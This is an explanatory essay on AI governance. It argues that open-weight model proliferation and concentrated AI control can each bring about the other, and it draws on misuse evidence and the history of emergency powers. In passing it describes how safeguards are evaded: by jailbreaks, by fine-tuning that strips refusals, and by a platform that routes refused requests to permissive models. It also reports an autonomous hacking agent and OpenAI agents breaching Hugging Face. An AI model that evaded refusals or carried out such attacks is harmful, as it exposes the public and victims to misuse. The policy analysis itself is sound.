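# How AI Proliferation Disasters and AI Centralization Can Each Trigger the Other

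## The two dangers and how each might cause the other

AI proliferation is the spread of a dangerous AI capability to many actors, whether by release, theft, leak or independent copying. AI centralization is the narrowing of control over the most capable AI to one or a few companies or state bodies. Some writers on AI governance argue that either danger can cause the other, though people who argue about AI policy usually treat them as opposites, so that reducing one increases the other. A disaster that investigators trace to freely available models could give governments a reason to take control of AI and keep it. A tightly held AI project could leak, be robbed, or push outsiders into building their own copy.

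### Model weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training sets their values and is slow and expensive, but anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, bar a customer, patch the model or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Many developers who call their models "open"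 withhold both. This makes the models harder for scientists to reproduce but does little to prevent misuse, for which the weights are enough.

Publication is permanent because files are easy to copy. Once thousands of people have the weights on their own disks, no developer or court can find and delete every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the fact that developers lose control at the moment of publication. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but anyone who can change the weights can remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues describe two ways around these safeguards. Users can jailbreak a model by finding prompts that bypass its safeguards, or they can fine-tune it, at minimal cost, by training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes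 weakens the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Developers can also rarely enforce their licences. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used them.

Closed models have jailbreaks as well. The difference is that the developer of a closed model can watch for them and respond.

### Proliferation and the two kinds of centralization

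Open release is the most obvious route to proliferation, but thieves can also steal weights, an insider can leak them, and a rival can build a similarly capable model independently or by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, uses "proliferation" more broadly to include models that are small enough to train cheaply or that developers train out of regulators' sight. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. If that rate held for two years, the same performance would need roughly a seventh of the computation, so a capability can eventually spread even if nobody releases or steals anything.

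Corporate centralization means that a few firms own the best models and everyone else rents them. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers' share of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs at roughly 88%. The article argues for open models, and its writer works for Reflection, an AI company. The figure also measures market share, which is only a loose indicator of control over the most capable systems.

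A dominant company still operates under laws that a legislature can change, whereas a government that controls AI also has the police, the army and a large say over the laws. A government might take control by nationalizing the leading developers or by using licences to decide who may train a large model. Corporate control and state control can each turn into the other, because a government could seize a company's models and a company could become so indispensable that it dictates terms to governments.

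### The usual framing

In the usual framing, more openness leads to more misuse and less concentration of power, and more closure does the reverse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the greater present risk is the harm government restrictions on open models would do to innovation and liberty. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. On the other side, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them make biological weapons.

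Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They rate four possible futures on several risks. The two relevant here are misuse and "bad lock-in", by which they mean harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | What happens | Misuse | Bad lock-in |
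|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Companies develop AI with little government intervention | High | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races ahead and seeks control over AI worldwide | Low | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | States hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Low | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI together, then use them | Low | Mid |

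The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, not measurements. The first two rows show the usual trade-off, but in the other two, misuse falls while the risk of lock-in stays the same. Power over AI also depends on chips and computing capacity, and publishing a model's weights doesn't change who controls those. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

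More seriously, a table like this treats each scenario as fixed, but Barnett and Scher don't believe the scenarios would stay fixed. They have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch remains stable, and they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. They also count keeping advanced capabilities away from terrorists among the hard problems a US National Project would have to solve. A world can move from one scenario to another, and a harm listed in the table may cause the move.

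### The two paths

The first path leads from proliferation to centralization. It has four premises:

1. People use openly available models to cause a misuse catastrophe, that is, deliberate harm on a large scale.
2. Governments respond by taking emergency powers over AI: legal authority that they may use only in a declared or claimed crisis and that bypasses ordinary procedure.
3. Governments keep those powers after the crisis has passed.
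4. The powers they keep amount to entrenched control over AI, which those subject to it can no longer remove by ordinary political or legal means.

The second path leads from centralization to proliferation, in three premises:

1. Concentrating the most capable AI in a few hands attracts thieves and leakers, or provokes outsiders to copy it.
2. Some of the attempts succeed.
3. What gets out spreads far enough to do large-scale harm.

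Each path requires all of its premises to hold, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. If, for illustration, every premise had an even chance, the first path would have a one-in-sixteen chance and the second a one-in-eight chance. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think the whole path unlikely. But entrenched control is by definition very hard to undo, so a one-in-sixteen chance of it is not small.

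To bear on the choice between openness and closure, either path must also lead to a worse result than the alternative would have. The disaster must be one that closed models would have prevented or made smaller. If the attackers could have done the same with a subscription to a closed model, openness did not cause it. Likewise, a concentrated project that suffers one theft may still put less capability into circulation than several companies that publish everything they make. The second path is a strong objection to centralization only if concentration makes dangerous capabilities spread faster or further than they otherwise would. If concentration merely fails to stop the spread, the objection is much weaker.

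The two paths can also form a cycle. A government that takes lasting control of AI after a disaster is then running a concentrated project, which is the start of the second path. If that project's weights are stolen and used to cause another disaster, the first path could begin again.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026 anyone can download models that trail the best publicly available closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, its latest overall estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index, found on December 3 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days.

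Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. By a generous standard, an open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not always release their best work.

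The lag may also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, if restrictions on chips and distillation prove effective. For the first path, the lag provides advance warning. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, a downloadable one will probably have it within a year, unless developers stop publishing their models.

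### What would count as evidence

No AI misuse catastrophe has happened. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety. The warning is sound for future models but seems slightly too strong for older ones, because people have had plenty of time to cause mass harm with them if that were easy. Nobody can observe the first path from end to end, so each premise needs its own evidence, and much of it has to come from fields other than AI.

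Experiments would support the claim that open models can enable a disaster if novices got further with a dangerous task using an open model than using a search engine. A real attack that the attackers could not have carried out without a downloaded model would be stronger evidence. Test scores are more plentiful but weaker evidence. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Experiments that found no benefit to novices would weaken the claim, as would evidence that attackers get stuck on practical steps that a model can't help with.

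The premise would also be weaker if defenders gained more from open models than attackers do, which is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its own. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

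Officials' responses to terrorist attacks, epidemics and smaller AI alarms are evidence of whether governments would adopt emergency powers after an AI disaster. Sweeping powers adopted within weeks would support the premise, while ordinary legislation, lawsuits against the developer or inaction would count against it. Officials' beliefs about the cause of the disaster matter more at this step than the true cause, because a government that wrongly blamed an open model might respond just as it would if the model were responsible.

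It takes years to see whether emergency powers persist. The ratchet effect is the claim that state power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. If the claim is right, we would expect legislators to renew emergency powers repeatedly and quietly turn emergency rules into ordinary law. Powers that lapsed on schedule would be evidence against it. A fair test also needs a baseline, because a government's surveillance powers might have grown without the crisis.

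Historical evidence is weakest for the last premise of the first path. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The holder may be a government or a company. Entrenched control over AI is a less demanding condition, since the majority need not have lost everything else, but their account of how entrenchment would work still applies. Heads of state have always needed generals, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, and AI systems that did this work would remove that need. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could also shut out challengers. No past emergency law came with comparable means of entrenchment. A surveillance statute that has lasted twenty years is therefore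 evidence that such laws persist, but it is weak evidence of entrenchment if parliament could still repeal it.

Evidence on the second path is easier to find, because theft, leaks and copying already happen. Attempts aimed specifically at concentrated projects would support the first step, as would rival programmes whose founders started them because they were shut out, but copying that was happening anyway would not. Distillation is close to a real-time test of whether the attempts succeed. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to it, which several of those developers deny, and Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026. If Chinese models now fall further behind, closure will have slowed the copying, though the chip restrictions that arrived at about the same time will make it hard to say by how much.

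A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so even a successful theft may give the capability to only one more state. To judge whether theft leads to proliferation, we need evidence of whether stolen or leaked material later reached criminals, how soon, and how much damage they did with it.

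## Whether openly available models could cause the disaster

The first premise of the first path is that people misuse openly available models to cause a catastrophe. Whether they could depends on how much those models add to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk of misuse that open models create beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search.

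The answer depends on whether the analyst compares open models with the internet or with closed models. An open model that explains laboratory methods better than a search engine has some marginal risk over the internet, but it has none over closed models if a closed model would have given the same explanation. The comparison with the internet tests whether AI matters, so only the comparison with closed models tests whether openness does.

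Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk: identifying the threat and who is likely to carry it out, estimating how much of that harm already happens, listing existing defences, assessing the evidence that open models add to the harm, judging how easily defences could adapt, and stating the assumptions behind the estimate. They used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people. On biology, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information, and they suspected that lack of information wasn't the main obstacle to an attack.

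These conclusions date from February 2024 and concern much weaker models than today's. The conclusion about software flaws also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

### Biology

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a laboratory experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed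 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no benefit from AI, but Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

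The smaller measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

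The trial is weaker evidence about terrorism than its subject suggests. A real attack would be harder, because attackers would have to obtain the materials and laboratory that the researchers supplied, and would have to combine the tasks into one project, which the participants never did. But the participants were novices using models from mid-2025. Someone with training would know which of a model's answers to distrust, and newer systems may be more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. The Forum is an industry body that also helped to fund the trial.

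The trial tested only closed models, but the researchers ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so they are a fair stand-in for downloadable models of similar ability. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so people could probably download one of comparable general ability by early 2026. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an open model of that generation helps a beginner beyond what the internet offers, which is probably not much.

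An openly available model could make a difference by answering the few questions that closed models refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological research on its Claude models that could have supported weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept that researcher away from its more capable models. In another case, a user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically passed refused requests to other, more permissive models. Singh doesn't say whether those models were open-weight, but open-weight models could be used in the same way.

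According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic said that the users in these cases were working scientists and that it could not assert they had bad intentions. The cases still show that the people likely to get the most from a model may already have laboratory experience, and nobody has measured the benefit to them in a trial like the one in Boston.

### Cyberattack

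A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so tests can more closely resemble real attacks. The British estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months rests on two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. In the second, models must break into a simulated network without help. One such network imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

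Open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

These tests measure skill under easy conditions, since the simulated networks have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. If the lag held, open models would catch up with them between August and November. In a later joint British and American test, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

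Safeguards did little to restrict what the open models would do in either evaluation. Peter Garraghan, who runs a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has a version with its refusals removed (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). For the first path, it is safest to assume that anyone can get an open model to do whatever it is capable of.

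Real attacks are harder to interpret than test scores. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a campaign in 2026 by a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, to run attacks autonomously. The hacker set the task, and an AI agent looked for vulnerable systems, chose which flaws to try and attempted to break in. None of its attempts succeeded. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker had stolen data from three organisations, but the hacker ran those operations by hand, using conventional methods.

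The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service rather than downloading the model, so DeepSeek could in principle have closed the account, as any closed developer could. Unit 42 believes the hacker settled on DeepSeek because its safety controls were minimal. A closed developer could have equally minimal controls, though OpenAI told Unit 42 that its own safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign.

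Attackers have done much worse with a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently Russian, that used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. On this evidence, open models have added little to what attackers could already do with closed ones.

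The evidence is lopsided, though, because Anthropic can see what its customers do and publishes a selection of the worst cases, while nobody can write the same report about a model running on a criminal's own computer. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek campaign only because the agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet. So we can't tell from the lack of documented attacks with downloaded models whether such attacks are rare or common and well hidden.

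### Open models in defence

Marginal risk also depends on how much open models help defenders. Their supporters most often cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July 2026. Leading closed models had refused to help the company reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 logged events. Over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, then signed a letter urging American policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

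Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, replied that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but that where attackers have a strong natural advantage, openness seems at least as likely to favor them as to favor defenders. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question for each model. Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so both have a financial interest in the debate.

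Amodei's point seems strongest in biology. A software company can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and people have to agree to take it. In cyber, the Hugging Face case shows a real need, but open weights are only one way of meeting it. Closed developers can also give verified defenders versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, but they work badly in an emergency. An opinion article in Mint describes how OpenCode, a maker of coding tools, came under attack for 48 hours in October 2026 and lost the help of closed models when their filters were triggered. OpenAI happened to admit OpenCode to its programme during the attack because OpenCode had applied beforehand. The article proposes an emergency line through which the US government would grant such access for a few days.

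### Who gets the blame

Officials will react to what they believe caused a disaster, and investigators of a cyberattack will often have little evidence. Developers receive no record of what their models do on private hardware. Anthropic's investigators say they can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication, because lone hackers can now do what once required a state. Some of the criminals in its report used access keys stolen from their victims. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* on an AI agent that takes over other people's unprotected models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Tracing such an attack to its model would lead investigators to another victim rather than the attacker.

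There may be no single model to blame. The hacker in the DeepSeek case had also set up several others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. If a closed model did nine-tenths of the work on a future attack and an open one supplied the step that the closed one had refused, each developer could truthfully say that the other's model was partly responsible.

People are already filling such gaps with guesses. The Mint article says that attackers get around filters by using open models with their safeguards removed, and it cites two recent hacking campaigns, but it doesn't name the model used in either. The Cato Institute's defence of open models wrongly attributes the Hugging Face attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's systems. It also lists Hillary Clinton among the public figures who consider open models riskier than equally powerful closed ones, so some politicians would already suspect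 open models if a disaster happened. The Hugging Face breach set off a new argument about open weights, even though a closed laboratory's agents carried it out.

Restricting open models beforehand would not prevent a disaster that governments wrongly blamed on them. If an open model did play a decisive role but nobody can prove it, governments may use the powers they gain after the disaster against something else. The chance that governments react as if an open model caused a catastrophe therefore differs from the chance that one actually does, and could easily be higher.

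### What kind of disaster is plausible now

Based on evidence from 2026, the most likely disaster is a wave of cyberattacks in which attackers use open models for much of the work. They could cause it just by doing more of what they already do. At AISI's prices, a thousand full-length runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200. Criminals already operate at a scale where that would matter. According to the Mint article, the FBI said in October that a single gang had locked up the systems of at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators. A wave that shut down many hospitals at once would probably kill people, though the damage would be recoverable. It is uncertain whether open models would make the wave much worse than closed models accessed through stolen accounts.

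A trained scientist could also plausibly use an open model to save months of planning, and this would be very hard to detect. It remains conjecture that a beginner could download a model and start a pandemic. In the Boston trial, 73 of the 77 novices with AI failed to finish even a simplified sequence of tasks with the materials provided. They used models from mid-2025, and unless someone repeats the experiment with newer ones, the result could change without warning.

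## Why emergency powers might outlast the emergency

Officials who believed that an open model had caused a catastrophe might take emergency powers over AI, but the first path continues only if they keep those powers rather than give them up a year later. The best-known argument that governments do keep such powers comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's book on the growth of the American federal government. According to the summary on Econlib, an economics website, the government grew mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it took on new taxes, programmes and regulatory powers. It shed many of them afterwards but never returned to its earlier size.

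### How the ratchet is supposed to work

Higgs divides a crisis into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace, expands quickly when the crisis comes, stays large while it lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes ordinary growth. The ratchet effect is the gap between the size of government when ordinary growth resumes and the size it would have reached by then without the crisis.

In a crisis, governments often order people to supply labor and goods that they could buy with tax money, and Higgs thinks they do so to hide the cost. A government that hires soldiers at market wages has to raise taxes, which voters notice, but if it drafts them and fixes prices, much of the cost falls on the draftees and sellers and appears in no budget. A crisis therefore leaves governments with new powers as well as debts.

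Several things keep the retrenchment from being complete. A crisis agency's staff and clients would lose a great deal if it closed, while each taxpayer would gain very little. Courts that uphold a power in wartime create a precedent, and Bradley (2013) describes the worry that such precedents distort the law in normal times. People also get used to a measure and stop seeing it as exceptional. Higgs also points to officials' careers in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. The Americans who ran the War Department in the 1940s went back to their law offices and universities with the contacts and beliefs they had acquired in the department, and they shaped foreign policy for decades.

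Emergency powers can outlast the emergency without anyone planning it, because leaving "temporary" measures in place is easier than ending them (Econlib 2006). Officials could also exploit this tendency deliberately.

Some crisis powers disappear. Mises Wire's *The "Ratchet Effect"* notes that rationing and blackouts ended after 1945, while the withholding of income tax from wages stayed. Rationing annoyed every household every week, whereas withholding takes money that workers never hold, and a limited number of employers collect it. Emergency controls on AI might also last longer if most people rarely notice them and a few companies carry them out.

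### Ratchet, displacement and ordinary growth

In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that British public spending rose in steps. In their account, voters' ideas about a tolerable tax burden hold spending down in quiet times. A war forces taxes up, voters get used to paying more, and peacetime spending settles at a higher level than before. This older theory, known as the displacement effect, covers only taxes and spending, while Higgs's ratchet also covers powers that cost little or nothing, such as a law that lets a president seize factories.

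Both effects differ from ordinary growth in public spending, which happens as populations age or richer voters ask for more services. In the invented example below, two countries go through the same crisis. In each, public spending starts at 20% of national income and would rise by 0.2 percentage points a year even without the crisis.

| Year | Stage | Without a crisis | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
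| 5 | Crisis begins | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 | Peak | 21.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 12 | Retrenchment over | 22.4 | 27.0 | 22.4 |
| 25 | Ordinary growth | 25.0 | 29.6 | 25.0 |

Country A has a ratchet. At the peak, it spent 18.4 points more than it would have without the crisis, and a quarter of that increase, 4.6 points, remained. Country B's spending returned fully to the path it would have followed without the crisis. It was four points higher in year 25 than when the crisis began because of ordinary growth. Comparing only those two years would make that growth look like an effect of the crisis.

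Suppose that Country B also passed a law during the crisis that lets ministers shut down any company's computers, and never repealed it. Its spending shows no displacement, but the law is still a ratchet in Higgs's sense. An AI emergency could easily leave behind a law like this.

### Tests on public spending

Economists usually test for displacement by fitting a trend to a long series of government spending figures, often adjusted for population, prices and national income, and checking whether the trend is higher after a crisis than before. Higgs complains that many of them found no lasting rise and concluded that crises don't explain the growth of government. Others treated wars as outliers and removed them from the data. He replies that his claim was never only about spending, and that the most important legacies of crises are institutional and ideological.

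The reply is fair, but it makes his thesis much harder to refute, since a determined historian can find some institutional legacy of almost any crisis. His followers sometimes stretch the thesis further, as when the Mises Wire article lists Medicare (1965) and the Affordable Care Act (2010) as crisis expansions. The thesis can't be refuted if every large programme counts as the product of a crisis.

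A good test would compare countries that had a crisis with similar ones that did not, but such countries are hard to find. A discussion on Econlib (2014) considered the economist Tyler Cowen's counterexample of Sweden, which acquired a large government without fighting in either world war. A defender of Higgs answered that Sweden had lived through the same crises without the fighting, and that its spending trend changed in the 1930s and fell back only partly after 1945. Another reader observed that some key steps came just before 1914, including the constitutional amendment that allowed an American income tax. This suggests that ordinary political change had already enabled growth that the wars then accelerated.

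### States of emergency across countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared periods with and without a declared state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in a given year were normally 4%, for example, it would be 7% under an emergency.

It isn't clear how much of the difference the emergencies caused. Governments declare them when a country is already in trouble, and the war, unrest or ambitious leader behind the declaration may itself be damaging democracy. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 59% and compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a democracy's illness and may also make it worse. Part of the association may come from how democracy is measured, because restrictions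 imposed under an emergency can themselves count as a loss of democracy. The result also concerns only the period when an emergency is in force, and a country that loses some freedom for a year could still recover all of it.

In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) counted at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Because declarations are so common, one alone is weak evidence that a country is sliding into dictatorship. The decision to declare an emergency also depends on more than the size of the threat. Governments were more likely to declare one over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and Bjørnskov and Voigt found evidence that even coup leaders' governments respond to constitutional limits.

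Terrorism is a closer analogy to a misuse catastrophe. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More attacks made a declaration more likely, and a declaration generally led to substantially more repression. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks. That could mean emergencies fail to prevent attacks, but governments also impose them where they expect more terrorism, so the same selection problem applies.

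Comparing emergencies under different legal rules gives a better clue to misuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the more basic human rights suffer afterwards. They also found that natural disasters of the same severity kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They hadn't expected this, and the explanation they find most plausible is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. Countries don't adopt constitutions at random either, but governments at least don't choose when earthquakes happen. Outright illegality is less common. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and found that 115 were unlawful, and that autocracies were more likely to break the law.

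Governments can also do lasting damage to democracy without declaring an emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively rates the last two as more likely. If this is right, researchers who count formal emergencies will miss some of the lasting expansion of state power, because a new agency with an ordinary budget can continue without a renewed emergency declaration.

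### The American record

A US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, according to the journalist Becky Little. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner.

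Fifty years later there are far more national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Of these, 47 or 48 were still in force, depending on how one counts the southern border emergency, which Joe Biden ended and Donald Trump reinstated. The status of another ten is unclear because the list shows neither a renewal nor an end for them. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 in force in February 2021. The oldest still in force concerns Iran and dates from November 1979.

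The safeguards in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 failed because ending an emergency is harder than continuing one. A president can renew an emergency with a signature. Congress can vote to end one by simple majorities in both houses, but if the president vetoes the resolution, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. *Спецрежимный президент*, a survey of American emergencies in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, recounts that Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's border emergency but failed to override his veto. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress itself ended. The Act also expects Congress to review each emergency every six months, but Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that earlier investigations found no evidence that it was doing so properly.

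Inertia seems to explain much of why emergency powers last. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George W. Bush, worked on the sanctions that followed the September 2001 attacks. Truthout quotes her as saying the framework became permanent because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She adds that nobody wrote those authorities with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind, though presidents later used them for both.

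The total exaggerates the problem in one respect. Most of these emergencies are sanctions programmes that block the property of particular foreigners, and presidents renew them because disputes with countries such as Iran and North Korea continue. Many emergencies have ended, including 23 of the 32 declared before the attacks of September 2001. Others have outlived their purpose. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies to keep export controls running when the ordinary law lapsed. They ended the first five, but Trump renewed the sixth in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent export-control law.

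Some of the emergencies in force already affect AI, including those on export controls, malicious cyber activity, the supply chain for information technology, and American investment in sensitive technology abroad. Barack Obama declared the cyber emergency in 2015 to block the property of foreign hackers, and Biden used it as part of the legal basis for his 2023 executive order on AI. A president who wanted emergency powers over AI might therefore not need to declare a new emergency. But a successor can quickly undo such a measure, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

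### The case against a ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend the view that constitutional limits should relax during an emergency. An obvious objection is that the relaxed limits might never tighten again. Posner and Vermeule deny that there is a systematic ratchet of this kind, and they try to show that people who believe in one have not explained how it works.

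Skeptics ask what mechanism would make emergency powers persist. They argue that legislators who pass a law in a panic can repeal it when they are calm. Interest groups may defend a power, but other groups will attack it. The many steps that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to enact. Citizens may get used to the new powers, but if they come to prefer more security and less liberty, it isn't obvious why their earlier preference should take priority. Some lasting changes may also be improvements that a government learned to make during the crisis. And some crises have had the opposite lasting effect, leaving people with more rights than before.

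Posner and Vermeule argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democratic failure is no more likely in an emergency than in normal times. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in a crisis but says the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

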